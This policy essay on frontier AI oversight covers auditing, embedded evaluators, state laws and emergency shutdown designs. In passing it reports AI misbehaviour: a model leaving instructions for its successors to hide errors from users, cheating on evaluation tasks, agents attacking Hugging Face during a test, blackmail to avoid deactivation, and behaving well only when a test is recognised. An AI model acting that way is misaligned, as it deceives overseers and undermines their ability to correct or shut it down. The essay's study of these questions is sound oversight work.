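Most governments require companies to hire private auditors to check their accounts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. The auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security against non-public evidence, including training records, the internal workings of models and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a test of one model can miss a danger that comes from how the company uses it.

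Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for leading developers |
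| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At Davis-Besse, an AAL-1 auditor might have read FirstEnergy's letters and looked at the photographs it supplied. An AAL-2 auditor would probably have asked for the cleaning videos and seen the acid deposits. But neither could have ruled out that the company was hiding something else. An AI regulator that fears deception can't yet buy an audit that would rule it out.

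The argument for private auditors is mainly about capacity. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff and speed, and the European AI Office's small safety staff supports this doubt. Private firms can pay more, specialise, and combine their skills for a large audit. To keep these firms honest, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor was found to have approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from it. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a job at a developer, and work on standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

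Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits. They know the work from experience, but they also stand to gain from the proposal. Private auditors would recruit from the same small group of specialists as governments, so licensing auditors would not immediately increase the number of people who can test a frontier model.

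What a regulator learns from an outside evaluation depends largely on who receives the results. Brundage and colleagues would give the full, unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and to regulators only "in some cases". In other cases, the regulator would read the summary, much as it now reads a system card. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so they want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

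### What the state laws compel

American states have begun to pass laws on private evaluators, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws passed so far. Most regulate the evaluators but leave developers free to ignore them.

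| Law, all from 2026 | What evaluators must do | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Earn IVO status from a state agency by 2028 | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Register as AI auditors by 2029 | No duty to commission an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Be independent and qualified | Large frontier developers must undergo a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Compete for up to five places in a pilot | No general duty |

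Under SB 813, an organisation becomes an IVO by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire one, so the law by itself gives California officials no new information about any model. Developers could still feel pressure to get a certificate if customers, insurers or government buyers came to expect one, because a developer without it would look as if it had something to hide. California officials have since proposed that the state assign evaluators.

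Of the three states, only Illinois will require developers to accept an audit, starting in 2028. The audits concern catastrophic risk, which is the right subject for a regulator with emergency powers, but a yearly audit would often come too late. If auditors finished at Tarn's developer in January and the company released Tarn in March, officials who received the Friday email two weeks later would have a recent report about an older model. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months, which would shorten this delay but not eliminate it.

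Connecticut's pilot is smaller, but the state selects the IVOs and sets the standards they apply, two decisions that a developer would otherwise make or influence. Virginia has so far asked only for a study of whether IVOs are feasible.

Kalkar and colleagues think these laws concentrate too much on catastrophic risks from a few frontier models. They would have an IVO check only the screening if an employer used the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants. They also want each finding to apply only to the version and setting that the IVO tested. This is sound advice, since a model connected to a hospital's records may behave differently from the same model in a chat window. But officials facing a new jailbreak would rarely find a certificate that covered the exact product, so they would need someone who could start a new test at once.

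### Embedded evaluation

Evaluators already inside the developer are best placed to start at once. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission's AI Office describes embedded evaluation as assessment by qualified outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

Evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, partly because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model. Apollo Research therefore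 wants outsiders to study the training itself, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and how staff responded to warning signs.

OpenAI has published an example of what such a study might find. While the company was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who received only the finished model would see its behavior but not how that behavior developed.

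In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. That month the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The AI Office cites the letter, a white paper by the research institute GovAI and a set of principles from Apollo Research as examples of the approach.

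Anthropic moved first, naming Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October it gave six METR researchers employee-level access. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up development of its next models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI. Officials elsewhere had no comparable outside account of this work.

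OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

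Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports them, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work covers less than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. California officials would particularly want to know whether it does, since SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI and Transluce already plan a longer assessment for early 2027.

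### Who selects, pays, grants access and publishes

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others. UK AISI, for instance, has its own staff and budget but has to ask developers for access.

| | Who selects the evaluators? | Who pays them? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British government | British government | Developer | UK AISI, subject to confidentiality |
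| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic may approve reports from new firms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Nobody at OpenAI; it covers only computing and equipment | OpenAI | Transluce, with redactions by OpenAI |

Much of the attention has gone to evaluators' finances. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field has no viable business model yet (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee, and Apollo Research bars employees with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to grant it access again. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Kalkar's paper, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged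 access "comes at a cost".

Developers can also choose evaluators who study the questions that are least awkward for the developer. As a partial remedy, the AI Office plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from a developer's financial, managerial and operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Developers would still choose their evaluators, but a poor score would make a bad choice visible. When the Commission evaluates a model under its own powers, it appoints the experts itself.

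What an evaluator can find depends on its terms of access. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or reveal intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider can't easily tell which reason is the real one. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. The nursing home staff who tipped off inspectors in Ayres and Braithwaite's account would probably have kept quiet if management had needed to be told first.

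OpenAI's staff may also be cautious because the company dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who saw their colleagues dismissed will probably hesitate before talking to METR.

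Publication has caused the most open disagreement. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions and that the evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

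Companies' legitimate trade secrets can also be evidence of danger. A description of how OpenAI rewards its models in training might help a competitor, and might also explain why the models cheat. Under its agreement, Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which regulators know least about. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce names no government body among the recipients.

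The best of the new terms let evaluators disclose the limits of their work. Apollo can state publicly which questions it could not answer and how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce will list each request for access that OpenAI refused. These disclosures give outsiders a way to tell when a company is withholding something, which Milgrom's model of disclosure requires and system cards do not provide. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused to show it a set of test results, the Commission would know which results to request under Article 91.

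### Does embedding lead to capture?

Kalkar and colleagues worry that developers will define what independent evaluation means. If evaluators get used to working on a company's premises and terms, they may study what the company finds useful rather than what the public needs to know. Goodfire's project gives this concern some support, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism of all four pilots. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check the article's facts, but Apollo's and Transluce's announcements confirm the restrictions.

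Better evidence comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported that OpenAI's feedback had led them to change their report's structure, emphasis and tone, though they said that no other change mattered to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. That concern was public-spirited, but it gave them a reason to be gentle even without any threat from OpenAI.

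The same investigation shows the value of on-site access. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site. They noticed gaps in the records and went back twice, and on the last visit they received a more complete set of transcripts. If they had relied on whatever OpenAI emailed them, they might not have noticed that anything was missing.

The earlier toy example gives rough numbers for this trade-off. Suppose that, as before, 5% of models are dangerous. Outsiders who can use only the public product catch 30% of the dangerous models, while embedded evaluators catch 80%, and both wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. With the outsiders' test, the regulator's expected loss is 4.6 per model. With the embedded test, it is 2.35 if every alarm reaches the regulator, and about 3.7 if redactions and arguments about tone block half of them. With these invented numbers, the embedded evaluators remain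 more useful until about 85% of their alarms fail to reach the regulator.

In practice, the missing alarms would tend to be the most serious ones, because a developer has the most reason to contest those. A regulator that doesn't know about the missing half would also be too confident about models that seem to have passed, putting the chance of danger at 1.2% when it is 3.2%. So a captured evaluator can still be worth having, provided officials know roughly how captured it is.

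Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks for long periods. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, whereas METR has six people to read an entire company's output and design tests as well. Their legal positions also differ. Bank examiners work for the government, report to it, and stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

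If evaluators had been embedded at Tarn's developer on the Friday evening, they could have tried the researcher's prompt within hours on a version without safeguards. Officials would have benefited only if the evaluators' contract, or a law, let the evaluators share the result without asking the developer. The AI Office can raise this at an online workshop in January 2027, where it plans to discuss how long embedded evaluators should stay, on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks about rotation and cooling-off periods, which would address the risk that evaluators grow too close to their hosts.

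### Limits that independence does not remove

Even a government-employed evaluator with inside access to a developer would be working with immature methods. Evaluators often learn little from a test about how a model will behave outside it, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together, because more things can vary. One such group carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

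Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which UK AISI criticised its own field's tests for scheming, meaning a model's secret pursuit of aims its developer does not share. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid deactivation. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. It is useful to know that the model could do this, but the result would be poor grounds for an emergency order because it does not show how often the model would do it in ordinary use.

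Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI supports the earlier warning that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise any test and behave well during it, and that the independent test still catches 80% of the rest. A model that passes then has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. Passing a second test by a different team, which a regulator would normally ask for, would lower that chance only to 3.3%, because the models that recognised the first test would recognise the second one too. If no models recognised the tests, the chance would be 1.2% after the first pass and 0.3% after the second.

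Embedded evaluators can partly get around this by reading records of a model doing real work for the company's engineers, where there are fewer signs of a test. Some evaluators can also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while reasoning. But the records are enormous, and in the Hugging Face case METR and Redwood had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

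Evaluators also have to decide what to count. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Either choice is defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the task but might have been able to do it honestly if cheating had been impossible. If a regulator had announced that it would halt any model with a horizon above 100 hours, OpenAI's lawyers would have cited the lower figure, and the regulator would have had to justify the higher one to a judge.

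## How could a halt be ordered before testing is complete?

Evaluators need days or weeks to test a frontier model properly, but anyone who learns of a new jailbreak can use it the same evening. A regulator may therefore have to order a halt before testing can show whether it is justified. Several proposals from 2026 would allow this, but they differ on how sure officials must be before they act and what happens to the order while testing continues.

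### Three designs for an emergency order

In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked California's agencies how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be shut down. The Government Operations Agency answered on 16 November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its four outside advisers included Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

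The agency recommends letting state officials halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. Developers of large models would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The agency also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, who would otherwise hire their own.

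These recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Jefferson Public Radio reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom has presented the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Rasser proposes a federal agency built around CAISI, with leaders on fixed terms and a protected budget. If the agency learned of a credible, acute threat, it could open a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Independent evaluators would check the agency's finding, and the agency would have to give a written decision within 30 days.

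The main bill in Congress on emergency orders is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

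| | California | Rasser | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies an order | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | A credible, acute threat | A serious incident that has already happened |
| When the order starts | At once | After a 72-hour review | As soon as the developer can carry it out |
| When it ends | When the imminent danger has passed | When a deadline passes without the required finding | No date |
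| Who examines it later | Office of Emergency Services, courts | Independent evaluators, courts | Congress receives a report; courts |

Another federal bill could weaken California's plan before it starts. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not list shutdown orders, but California's officials would lose much of the information they need to decide when to issue one. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. OpenAI's June blueprint would write laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

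### Blocking a model before its release

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind put more weight on the period before release, when a delay is less disruptive and nobody yet depends on the model. Shortly before the government halted Fable 5, Dario Amodei wrote that regulators should have a frontier model's release "blocked or reversed" if it fails high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks and publish the results, which the agency could act on.

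In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. According to TechCentral, developers would handle flaws found after release through a managed patching process.

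Either plan would give officials test results to consult in an emergency, but somebody may still find a flaw after the tests are over, as with Fable 5. Patching would be sensible if the developer agreed that the flaw was serious. If the developer disagreed, somebody would need the power to overrule it, which Amodei's agency would have. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, doubts that a voluntary body could overrule a developer. He points out that international standards bodies in banking worked because members faced real consequences for ignoring them.

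Pressure to finish quickly could also easily lead to rushed tests on release day, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, whether or not the company plans to sell them. An official with a three-month-old assessment of Tarn would already know on Friday evening how well it could hack without its safeguards, and would only need to find out whether the new jailbreak removed them.

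### What sets off an order

California's officials would have to predict that a catastrophe is imminent or that people may lose control of a model, which would require nearly all the information that the regulator in the Tarn case lacked. The plan also has another condition that is much easier to check. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer is responsible for containing the danger, and the state steps in only if the developer cannot or will not. An official can check whether a company has switched a model off by trying to use it. But the condition also lets the company offer a lesser measure, as FirstEnergy did, and officials would again have to judge whether it was enough.

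The AI Kill Switch Act avoids prediction by requiring a "covered incident" to have already occurred. Covered incidents include unintended model behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Officials can count deaths without knowing much about AI, although they may need help tracing them to a model. Other incidents take far more expertise to identify, such as a model concealing a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system, because researchers could argue for months about what a model intended.

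Requiring an incident also means waiting for harm before ordering a halt. The Friday email about Tarn describes no attack on anyone, and a jailbroken model that writes attack code is doing what its user asked, so this probably would not be a covered incident. On the same reading, the secretary could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June, which its critics might count in the bill's favour.

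The bill might not even cover the attack that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside "structured testing" and involve systems that a developer makes available to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and they used an unreleased model. The secretary could argue that the test was over once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, much as the European Commission compares the agents to an escaped virus. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI had made the model available to anyone.

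Officials also have to hear about incidents. Kuang explains that SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so a hacked website may not qualify. A 48-hour deadline would not help if the company has no duty to report the incident, so California's agency also wants to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

### Evidence and the burden of proof

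Courts could interpret "compelling" evidence in many ways, so a bill would have to define it. If judges decided that officials must be nearly certain, California could not act on an alarm from the independent test in the earlier toy example, since only about 30% of those alarms were right. "Credible" evidence is a lower standard. A researcher with a good record might meet it within an hour by providing a transcript that others can reproduce.

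Under Rasser's design, the agency needs more evidence as time passes. A credible threat is enough to open the review, but to keep a restriction in place, the agency needs a finding that independent evaluators have validated. By then, the evaluators have had time to do this work. California would apply its one demanding standard on the first evening, when officials have the least information.

Rasser's proposal puts the burden of proof on the government throughout, and orders lapse if officials miss their deadlines. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model would stay offline if officials did nothing, whether they were overworked or unwilling to act. A developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused.

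A government that bears the burden of proof needs the power to demand evidence, because the developer holds most of it and could otherwise avoid a halt by delaying. Amodei's plan and the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan put the burden on the developer before release, as US law has done for new drugs since the thalidomide case. A legislature could require the developer to prove safety before release and the government to prove danger afterwards, but shift the burden back to any developer that withheld evidence officials asked for.

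### The mildest measure that would work

All three designs favour measures short of a full shutdown where those would be enough. Rasser would answer a narrow jailbreak with a patch and monitoring. The AI Kill Switch Act lists slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending particular accounts and moving services to an older version. For Tarn, the developer might send every request about software flaws to last year's model for a few days, a change that lawyers and schoolteachers would hardly notice.

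Officials can order a partial measure only if the developer can carry it out, and in June Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users. Proof that it could shut down its models completely would not have helped. The federal bill would also require developers to stay able to cut off an account, a user or a pattern of use. Al Bayan describes Californian containment plans that developers would draw up with their cloud providers. The plans would cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as customers' access. Outside technical bodies would test them regularly and check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

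Drills of this kind would suit a regulator with few experts. An official could ask Tarn's developer at three in the morning to block one harmless category of request for an hour, and time the response. If the developer failed, the regulator would have a reason to restrict Tarn until the developer fixed the problem, without having to know how dangerous the model was.

Choosing the mildest sufficient measure takes expertise, often more than ordering a full shutdown does. For example, officials who do not know which requests a jailbreak unlocks cannot tell whether blocking hacking requests would be enough. The legal test for a measure should therefore be based on what officials knew when they chose it, and the law should require them to narrow it as test results arrive.

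### An expiry date

A time limit changes how much evidence an official should want before ordering a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators need three days to check the report about Tarn, and that each day of a halt costs users $2 million. If the report is true, attackers will do $60 million of damage in those three days unless officials halt the model.

A halt that stops a real attack saves $54 million, which is the damage minus three days' cost to users. If the report is false and officials lift the order when the tests end, the mistake costs $6 million, so halting is worthwhile if the report has more than a 10% chance of being true. But if the order runs for 30 days whatever the tests find, a mistake costs $60 million, and the chance must exceed about 53%. A report with a 30% chance of being true would justify the short order but not the long one.

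California's plan requires officials to lift an order once the imminent danger has passed, which could be sooner than 30 days. But officials have to decide when it has passed, and an official who fears blame for the next attack has little reason to hurry. Rasser's orders expire automatically. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date, and neither did the order against Fable 5.

If a halt expires automatically, a developer can wait it out by giving evaluators slow or partial access. The law could pause the countdown while the developer withholds what evaluators need, much as Frances Kelsey could restart the FDA's 60-day deadline. Officials could abuse this rule by repeatedly asking for more documents, so a judge or another outsider should decide when to pause the countdown.

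### Courts and the finding that comes afterwards

Under California's plan, an order takes effect immediately and the developer can ask a court to suspend it. That keeps a dangerous model offline during the court case, but the right to go to court does little for a developer if the order ends before a judge rules, as the one in June did. The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers 60 days to challenge an order in a federal appeal court, but sets no deadline for the court's decision. It does not mention challenges by customers such as Legion LegalTech.

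A judge will rarely be able to tell whether a jailbreak is serious, but she can check that officials named the danger, considered a milder measure and had some evidence from someone other than the developer's rival. If officials issued a two-page statement of reasons with the order, she could start these checks promptly, and they would avoid the government's mistake in *Hornbeck*. She could read any secret parts of the statement in private.

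The designs differ most in who checks whether the order was right. Rasser's design requires independent validation while the order is in force. UA.News reports that California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. If that office had helped to issue the order, it would be reviewing its own work. The federal bill requires an audit of whether the developer obeyed and a report to Congress from the secretary who gave the order, but it doesn't require anyone outside the government to test the model.

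### The Friday email, day by day

Suppose the researcher's report about Tarn is true and serious, and the developer refuses to restrict the model because it expects to have a patch within days. Suppose also that evaluators already have access to a version of Tarn without safeguards. The table applies California's recommendations and Rasser's proposal as if both were law. The test results are invented.

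| Day | California | Rasser |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Officials ask the developer to contain the problem and ask Tarn's licensed evaluators to try the prompt | The agency finds the threat credible and opens its review |
| Saturday | Evaluators report that the prompt works on 90 of 100 harmful requests and that Tarn finds flaws no rival can find. The developer still refuses, so officials order it to block hacking requests | Evaluators get the same results, and the review continues |
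| Sunday | The developer's 48-hour incident report is due, if the law counts a jailbreak as an incident | The review continues |
| Monday | The developer asks a court to suspend the order, which stays in force | The review ends, and the agency orders the same block |
| Day 10 | Evaluators confirm that a patch works, and officials lift the order | Evaluators confirm that a patch works, and the agency can lift the order |
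| Day 33 | The Office of Emergency Services is investigating, with no fixed deadline | The written decision is due |

When the evidence is strong, California acts two days sooner. Rasser does not say that a review must take the full 72 hours, but his order comes after the review, and attackers could use Tarn over the weekend.

The result changes if the evidence is mixed. Suppose the prompt works on 30 of 100 requests, and the evaluators disagree about whether rival models could do the same. California's officials would struggle to call that compelling, so Tarn would stay as it is. But Rasser's agency could impose a temporary restriction on Monday and use the next 30 days to settle the disagreement. If the report is plainly wrong, neither government needs to issue an order, and the developer loses little more than a weekend's time.

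Legislators could combine the two by allowing a narrow restriction on the first evening, based on credible evidence, that would lapse after 72 hours unless the tests supported it. Under any of these approaches, a weekend is long enough for testing only because evaluators already have a copy of Tarn. If they had to negotiate for one on Saturday, regulators would still have only Friday's transcript when they made their decision on Monday.

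### The risk of abuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a federal kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. His institute had already warned that the government could now use export controls against any AI company it found inconvenient. The Cato Institute fears politically motivated orders, partly because it regards much use of AI as expression that the US Constitution protects.

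A good statute would partly guard against politically motivated orders. A law that lists deaths, cyberattacks and loss of control as grounds for an order gives officials less room to act against the opinions in a model's output than one that refers generally to public safety. Written reasons let a court examine the decision, and an expiry date limits the damage from a bad order. Fixed terms would make it harder for a president to dismiss an agency head who found no danger. California's officials can have political motives too, since many people expect Newsom to run for president and an order against an unpopular company could win votes.

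But a new law would not by itself remove the government's existing powers. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's standards body would leave the government free to use export controls as it did in June. Rasser's agency would too, unless Congress made its procedure the only way to halt a model on safety grounds. Presidents of both parties would probably resist that limit.

Thierer also doubts that the government could act in time. The June order took Fable 5 offline within hours, so officials can act quickly when a company runs the model itself and complies. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view better. It ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and no official could have ordered a halt without knowing whose model to stop.

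### The cost of false alarms

Even the good test in the earlier example raised more than two false alarms for every true one. A regulator that acted on every alarm would often interrupt a safe product, and hospitals and banks might hesitate to rely on any model the regulator could switch off. Rasser worries that unpredictable pauses would push customers towards cheaper Chinese models. Thierer predicts that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing to be safer.

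Partial measures and short limits reduce the cost of each mistake. With the invented numbers above, a false report costs $6 million if officials lift a full halt after three days. Blocking only requests about software flaws for the same period would cost $600,000, if those requests made up a tenth of Tarn's value to its users. Preventing one attack could outweigh the losses from many such mistakes. A halt is harder to justify when it endangers people, for example because a hospital has no backup. The AI Kill Switch Act requires officials writing the shutdown rules to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

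An order also works only if developers take it seriously. The bill allows fines of up to $20 million for each day a developer defies an order. Thirty days of defiance could cost $600 million, and the total would keep rising, whereas the EU's fine has a fixed maximum. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give officials direct access to a company's servers, so the government would still depend on the company to act.

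### When a developer refuses access

A regulator with few experts could order a halt if a developer refused to give evaluators access. Officials would not have to interpret any test scores, and the developer could end the halt at any time by granting access. Other simple triggers include a confirmed attack by the model or a missed reporting deadline. The European Commission's interim measures already work partly this way, because a missing risk assessment can be evidence of an infringement.

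Developers can have good reasons to refuse a demand for everything, including model weights and training records. A copy of the weights in a badly protected government office is a target for spies, and training records may contain customers' data. Careful companies will therefore refuse as well as reckless ones. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous and that half of the developers with dangerous models refuse. If 20% of developers with safe models also refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 12%. If officials ask for much less, such as an afternoon of tests on the developer's own computers, perhaps only 5% of developers with safe models will refuse. If half of the developers with dangerous models still refuse, a refusal raises the chance to about 34%.

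The law could require officials to make the narrower request first, and it could let a judge or an independent expert settle disputes within a day or two. It should also distinguish refusing to withdraw a model from refusing to let evaluators test it. In June, the administration said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5, but a developer can refuse to withdraw a model and still give officials the access they need to judge the danger.

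These simple triggers catch companies that break rules or have already had an accident. They would miss a developer that reports on time and allows inspections but has released a model with a dangerous flaw nobody knew about. Tarn's developer may be such a company. In that case, officials would need an evaluator's finding or would have to act on the researcher's word.

### Models that anyone can download

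No emergency order can recall a model whose weights are public. Lieu concedes in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that his bill would not reach open-weight models, because people who download them can change them however they want. According to Al Bayan, California's report also acknowledges that a model already running on independent servers is hard to disable. Officials could order cloud companies in their own country to stop hosting such a model. That would inconvenience casual users, but a criminal group with its own hardware would keep using it.

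A halt on an open-weight model is useful only before the weights are published. The case for acting on weak evidence is stronger then, because a developer can publish a month later if the alarm proves false but cannot take back weights that turn out to be dangerous. Hassabis would test both open and closed frontier models before release, but he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, rejects the premise and argues that broad access makes people safer than technical barriers do. Defenders do benefit from a model that nobody can switch off, but attackers get access to it at the same time.

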